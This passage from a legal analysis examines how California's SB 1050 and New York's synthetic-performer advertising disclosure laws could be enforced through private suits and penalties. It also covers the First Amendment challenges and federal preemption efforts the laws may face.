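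Private plaintiffs can sue under both California laws, but they can't collect the $2,500 penalties. The California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws* lists restitution and injunctions as their remedies and excludes damages. Restitution returns money that the advertiser obtained through the unlawful practice, while damages would also cover other harm, such as distress at having trusted a person who doesn't exist.

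Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* requires the plaintiff to have "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition". The False Advertising Law has the same requirement. California voters added the requirement in 2004 through Proposition 64, after complaints about lawyers who sued small businesses on behalf of the public without a client who had been harmed.

A viewer of an unlabeled advertisement must have bought something to have a loss that a court would recognize. Annoyance and wasted time don't count as lost money or property.

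A viewer who bought the skin cream for $40 could rely on *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), which concerned locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or had been partly assembled abroad. Although the locks worked, the California Supreme Court held that buyers had lost money if they relied on the label and wouldn't otherwise have bought the locks. The skin-cream buyer could argue that she wouldn't have bought the cream if she had known that the woman was generated. New York's smokers lost with nearly the same argument, so her case would be easier to make in California.

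The buyer would still have to connect her purchase to the missing label. If she had used the same cream for five years, or never noticed the synthetic woman in the ad, the omission caused her no loss. The company could also argue that whether the woman is real doesn't matter to someone choosing a moisturizer. The buyer could reply that the legislature found that consumers have "a substantial interest in knowing" about synthetic performers. That finding helps her show that the omission was important in general, but she must also prove that it affected her own decision.

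A customer who sues over a $40 jar of cream may not recover the full price even if she wins. The company will argue that the cream was worth most of what she paid. A court might award only the part of the price she paid because she believed the recommendation of the woman in the ad. That could be a dollar or two, and calculating it would probably require an expert.

A buyer who lost only two dollars could bring a large case by suing on behalf of many others. She must meet the lost-money rule herself and satisfy California's requirements for class actions, according to LegalFix's *Section 17535*, a copy of the False Advertising Law's provision on private suits. The court may also order the company to pay her lawyers if the case benefits the public. Opponents of the bill therefore had some reason to fear private lawsuits, even though buyers can't win damages.

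Actors are in a worse position to sue than buyers. An actress who lost the skin-cream job to the generated woman has lost money, but the loss came from the company's legal decision to use a synthetic performer. A label would not have given her the job. Her union, SAG-AFTRA, can't sue on the public's behalf unless it has lost money or property itself, but it can complain to a prosecutor. The statute expressly allows prosecutors to act on an association's complaint.

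### Ten advertisements

Suppose an online clothing shop makes and knowingly publishes ten different video advertisements, each with a prominent synthetic performer and no label. If each advertisement counts as one violation, New York's penalty would be $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each of the other nine, or $46,000 in total.

California's maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is ten times $2,500, or $25,000. The False Advertising Law could add another $25,000, for a maximum of $50,000. TechNet's coalition requested a $25,000 cap on penalties but didn't get it.

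New York's total assumes that the last nine advertisements are "subsequent" violations. If the shop published all ten at the same time, it could argue that none came after another, or that a violation is subsequent only if it is committed after a court has penalized the first. Under either argument, each advertisement would cost $1,000 and the total would be $10,000. The statute doesn't rule this out, but the more natural reading is that the second violation is subsequent to the first whether or not anyone has gone to court.

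It is also unclear whether violations in New York should be counted by advertisement. Croke Fairchild lists the placement and the day as other possible units and concludes that nobody can confidently predict the penalties for a large campaign. Reed Smith expects potential penalties to grow quickly for companies that run many advertisements.

California's courts have more experience with counting violations, though they have no fixed rule. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a case about newspaper advertising, an appeals court counted at least one violation for each publication, plus more for people who read the advertisement or responded to it. Under that approach, the penalty depends on the audience as well as the number of advertisements.

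*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how large the penalties can become. The attorney general sued the company over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted individual communications, such as brochures and the instruction leaflets packed with the implants, and found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalties totaled almost $344 million. The appeal court removed about $42 million for conversations between sales staff and doctors because the state hadn't proved what the staff said. It upheld the remaining $302 million and rejected the company's argument that the sum was unconstitutionally excessive.

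That case involved medical implants and patients' health, so a judge would be unlikely to treat a missing label on a clothing advertisement as equally serious. But if each copy of a brochure counts as a violation, a prosecutor can argue that each showing of an online video does too. The decision also confirms that a court can penalize the same marketing under both laws.

The next table applies different ways of counting violations to the clothing shop. In each state, the ten advertisements are assumed to have run for thirty days and appeared 10,000 times in total to 4,000 people, 200 of whom bought something.

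| One violation for each | Violations | New York | California, one law (maximum) | California, both laws (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Advertisement | 10 | $46,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Buyer | 200 | $996,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Advertisement per day | 300 | $1,496,000 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Person who saw one | 4,000 | $19,996,000 | $10,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
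| Showing | 10,000 | $49,996,000 | $25,000,000 | $50,000,000 |

If both California penalties apply, California's maximum total is $4,000 higher than New York's for any number of violations, because New York's penalty is lower for the first violation and the same for each later one. If only one California penalty applies, New York's total is higher from the second violation onward.

The similar totals are misleading because California's are maximums and New York's are fixed. A clothing shop can buy 10,000 online showings for a few hundred dollars, so a $50 million penalty for them would be absurd. A California judge could count every showing and still set the penalty at one dollar each, for a total of $10,000 under one law. A New York judge could reduce the total only by counting fewer violations, unless the constitutional limit on excessive fines applied. New York's courts are therefore more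 likely to count advertisements or campaigns than showings, but until one rules, the shop can't know whether it owes $1,000 or many times its annual revenue.

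## Free-speech and federal challenges to the two laws

An advertiser that objects to labeling its synthetic performers could ask a court to strike down either law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The federal government also threatens both laws, because President Donald Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override them. Neither law seems to have drawn a lawsuit by early December 2026, although a private suit could have gone unreported.

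### How courts judge a compelled label

American courts use three tests for laws that compel speech, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in a commentary on another California AI law. The choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
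| *Central Hudson* | Limits on truthful advertising for lawful products | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without restricting much more speech than it needs to |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising | A reasonable link to the state's interest, and no undue burden on the advertiser's speech |

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest, but held that the ban went too far because it also stopped utilities from advertising products that would have used less energy.

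*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact, since disclosing it leaves the rest of the advertisement intact.

Courts can block a required label for being too burdensome, even if it is factual. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with unlicensed pregnancy centers that California had ordered to put a notice in their advertisements. The state had shown only hypothetical harm, and a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. A year later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a San Francisco health warning that took up a fifth of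 each soda advertisement, because evidence suggested that a warning half that size would be enough.

The synthetic performer labels fit *Zauderer* well because they appear in advertisements and whether a performer exists is a matter of fact. A company could argue that the label is controversial because actors and studios are fighting over AI, but courts in California have read "controversial" more narrowly. In a case brought by X Corp., the trial judge, whose reasoning appears in the appeal decision on FindLaw, held that a disclosure doesn't become controversial just because it relates to a controversial issue. The judge also wrote that *Zauderer* is about burdens on speech, not merely logistical or economic ones. The Ninth Circuit later ruled for X Corp., but mainly because the reports it had to file weren't commercial speech, which an advertiser could hardly argue about an advertisement.

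A more recent case favors the states. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. In March, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that a federal court had found the law likely constitutional after concluding that it probably compelled only commercial speech. The case had reached the Ninth Circuit by July, when the advocacy group LASST filed a brief defending the court's conclusion about commercial speech (*xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). Even if xAI wins on this point, the ruling might not help advertisers, because a video selling skin cream is much more obviously commercial than a list of training data.

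California has also lost advertising cases. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that a shooting magazine and several gun groups would probably succeed in challenging the state's ban on firearm marketing attractive to minors, according to *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), a filing in a related case. Unlike that outright ban, SB 1050 lets the advertiser run the same video with one sentence added.

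### California's findings and wording

SB 1050 was clearly drafted with these tests in mind. In the findings printed on GovBuddy, the legislature calls the label "a purely factual commercial disclosure", which closely follows *Zauderer*, and declares it necessary to prevent deceptive or misleading advertising.

Judges decide for themselves whether a label is factual, so the legislature's description doesn't bind them. The finding about deception is more useful, because the Supreme Court has long accepted preventing deception as a reason to require a label. However, the findings cite no survey or complaint showing that synthetic performers have misled anyone, and after *NIFLA* a challenger would ask for that evidence.

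The findings also help California because they do not mention actors' jobs. The state can cite that omission if a challenger quotes Ashby's remark about AI replacing people to argue that the label is meant to discourage a lawful technique.

The limit to prominent performers also helps because it exempts some figures viewers barely notice. It would help more if it also exempted silent figures who react to the sales message.

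The model wording is short and neutral, and it doesn't make the advertiser criticize its own product. Because the wording comes from the statute, advertisers know what is acceptable. But the state is dictating a script, which can crowd out the advertiser's own message when space is short. A label that takes up two-fifths of a six-second radio spot, or most of the width of a phone banner, could be compared to San Francisco's soda warning. An advertiser would have a much better chance of winning an exemption for such formats than of overturning the whole law.

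SB 1050's severability clause would limit the damage from that kind of defeat, because if a court finds one application of the law invalid, the others survive. A court could therefore exempt six-second audio advertisements and leave the rule for television in place.

### New York's broader duty

New York's act contains no findings, so the state would have to explain the act's purpose in court. This is a modest disadvantage, because a state can defend a law without findings and Hochul has publicly described the duty as honest disclosure.

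The breadth of the labeling duty is a bigger problem. New York would have to justify requiring a label on a coffee commercial whose only synthetic performer is a customer at the back of the café, who seems unlikely to mislead anyone about the coffee.

A challenger would probably cite *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The court ruled against the state because consumers' curiosity alone wasn't a strong enough reason to compel even an accurate statement. In 2001 the court limited that ruling to cases where consumer curiosity is the state's only reason. New York would therefore need to argue that its label prevents a false impression, not just that it satisfies curiosity.

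Other features of New York's law make it easier to defend than California's. Advertisers can choose the shortest adequate disclosure, don't have to interrupt a radio spot, and are liable only if they actually know the performer is synthetic. The enacted text is also narrower than an earlier draft. 4As' *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition* warned that the draft might cover voiceovers, autotune and digital compositing (combining separate images into one).

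The freedom to choose the wording also creates uncertainty. Mondaq's *New York State of Mind* predicts that legal challenges and interpretation may take years to resolve the statute's ambiguities. An advertiser might argue that "conspicuously" is too vague to enforce, but would probably lose, because American consumer laws have used the word for decades and courts are used to interpreting it.

The basic requirement of both laws should survive a challenge under *Zauderer*. California's law is better documented and better matched to deception, while New York's interferes less with what an advertiser says.

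### "Severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech"

After the signing, MediaPost quoted the advertising industry's argument that SB 1050 "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". TechNet and its allies had given the reasoning in August, when they objected to labels on "advertisements that deceive no one", though they did not mention the First Amendment.

Under the First Amendment, the government can ban misleading advertising but needs a good reason to restrict honest advertising. The dispute is therefore largely about whether an unlabeled synthetic performer is misleading in itself.

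Suppose a coffee commercial features an AI-generated barista. The industry can argue that a human barista in the same commercial would probably be an actor who has never worked in a café, and that no label would be needed because viewers expect acting in commercials. The states can reply that viewers still assume the actor is a real person.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had answered the constitutional objection in April, when it analyzed the February version of the bill. It thought the state likely had a substantial interest in telling consumers that a performer is synthetic, for two reasons. Such performers can look flawless in a way that is impossible in real life, which the committee considered potentially deceptive in itself. Consumers may also want to consider whether a company uses human actors when deciding what to buy.

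The first reason is persuasive for skin cream and fashion but has little to do with the barista. It also applies to heavily retouched photographs of real models, which SB 1050 generally doesn't cover. The second reason applies to every product, but it comes close to the consumer curiosity that the Second Circuit rejected as a justification in the milk case. Many people care whether companies replace actors with AI, so a court might regard that concern as more than curiosity.

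Both sides could use testimony from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. In May, the foundation told state senators that SB 1050 builds on California's existing false-advertising law and doesn't redefine deception, which a defender of the law would want to show under *Zauderer*.

But the foundation also compared the label with phrases such as "actor portrayal", which advertisers use when viewers might otherwise believe they are watching a real customer, not whenever an actor appears. It therefore recommended limiting SB 1050 to realistic testimonials and professional endorsements. That limit would require a label for a generated patient praising a drug but not for the barista. Legislators didn't adopt it.

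Pennsylvania's approach is closer to what the industry wanted. In October its legislature passed a bill requiring disclosure when AI material misleads consumers about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of what is for sale, according to MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026). The bill is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge because misleading advertisements have little protection, but it is less useful to viewers who want to know whether the person in an ad is real.

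The possibility of a narrower rule doesn't by itself make SB 1050 unconstitutional. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court declined to strike down disclosure rules on that ground alone. The industry's complaint about unnecessary labels is reasonable as policy, but "severe" seems too strong a description of one sentence in a thirty-second video.

### The executive order and the federal agencies

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026), the same day Hochul signed New York's advertising law. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law by itself, so its effect depends on what the agencies, the courts and Congress do.

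The order required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. The list was to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information, and an advertiser using an AI tool could conceivably count as a deployer. The Commerce Department missed the deadline and still hadn't released a list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, after the Justice Department entered that case on 24 April.

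The suit challenged Colorado's law, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment of people by AI systems. It was the only state AI law that Trump's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* notes that the federal intervention appears to have been the first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

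The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but allowed some discrimination to promote diversity. That argument does not apply to the advertising laws, which do not concern race or sex.

Federal lawyers could instead argue that the labels burden trade between states, since national advertisers may have to change their campaigns nationwide. But both laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike. The Supreme Court also made such arguments harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's pork rules despite their effects on farmers elsewhere.

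Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it. The order required the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*.

The FTC published a draft on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive users if it secretly steers an AI system away from what they expect, even to comply with a state law. Its example is again Colorado. The FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, so the agency relies on a direct conflict between the two, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

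A synthetic performer label creates no such conflict, because the coffee company can leave the barista as the AI tool generated her and add a true sentence below. According to the draft, truthful statements by a company may prevent deception, and both advertising laws rely on that reasoning.

The FTC's authority to preempt state AI laws is also doubtful. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a note by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, told the FTC that it has no such authority.

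### Bills in Congress

The order can't override the two advertising laws, but Congress could by passing a valid statute, even if the laws comply with the First Amendment. Whether the statute overrode either law would depend on which state laws it covered.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development. A law requiring labels on advertisements probably falls outside that category, since it regulates what advertisers publish rather than how AI models are built.

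A Senate draft from September may be more dangerous for the states. It would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the final wording covered every state law about AI, SB 1050 would clearly be at risk because it applies only to generative AI. New York might keep part of its law, since that law probably also covers performers made with conventional graphics.

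Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly.

States were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Newsom signed SB 1050 three months after that report. California's law takes effect on 1 January, but advertisers can ask a court to block it before then, as xAI did with a law in Colorado.
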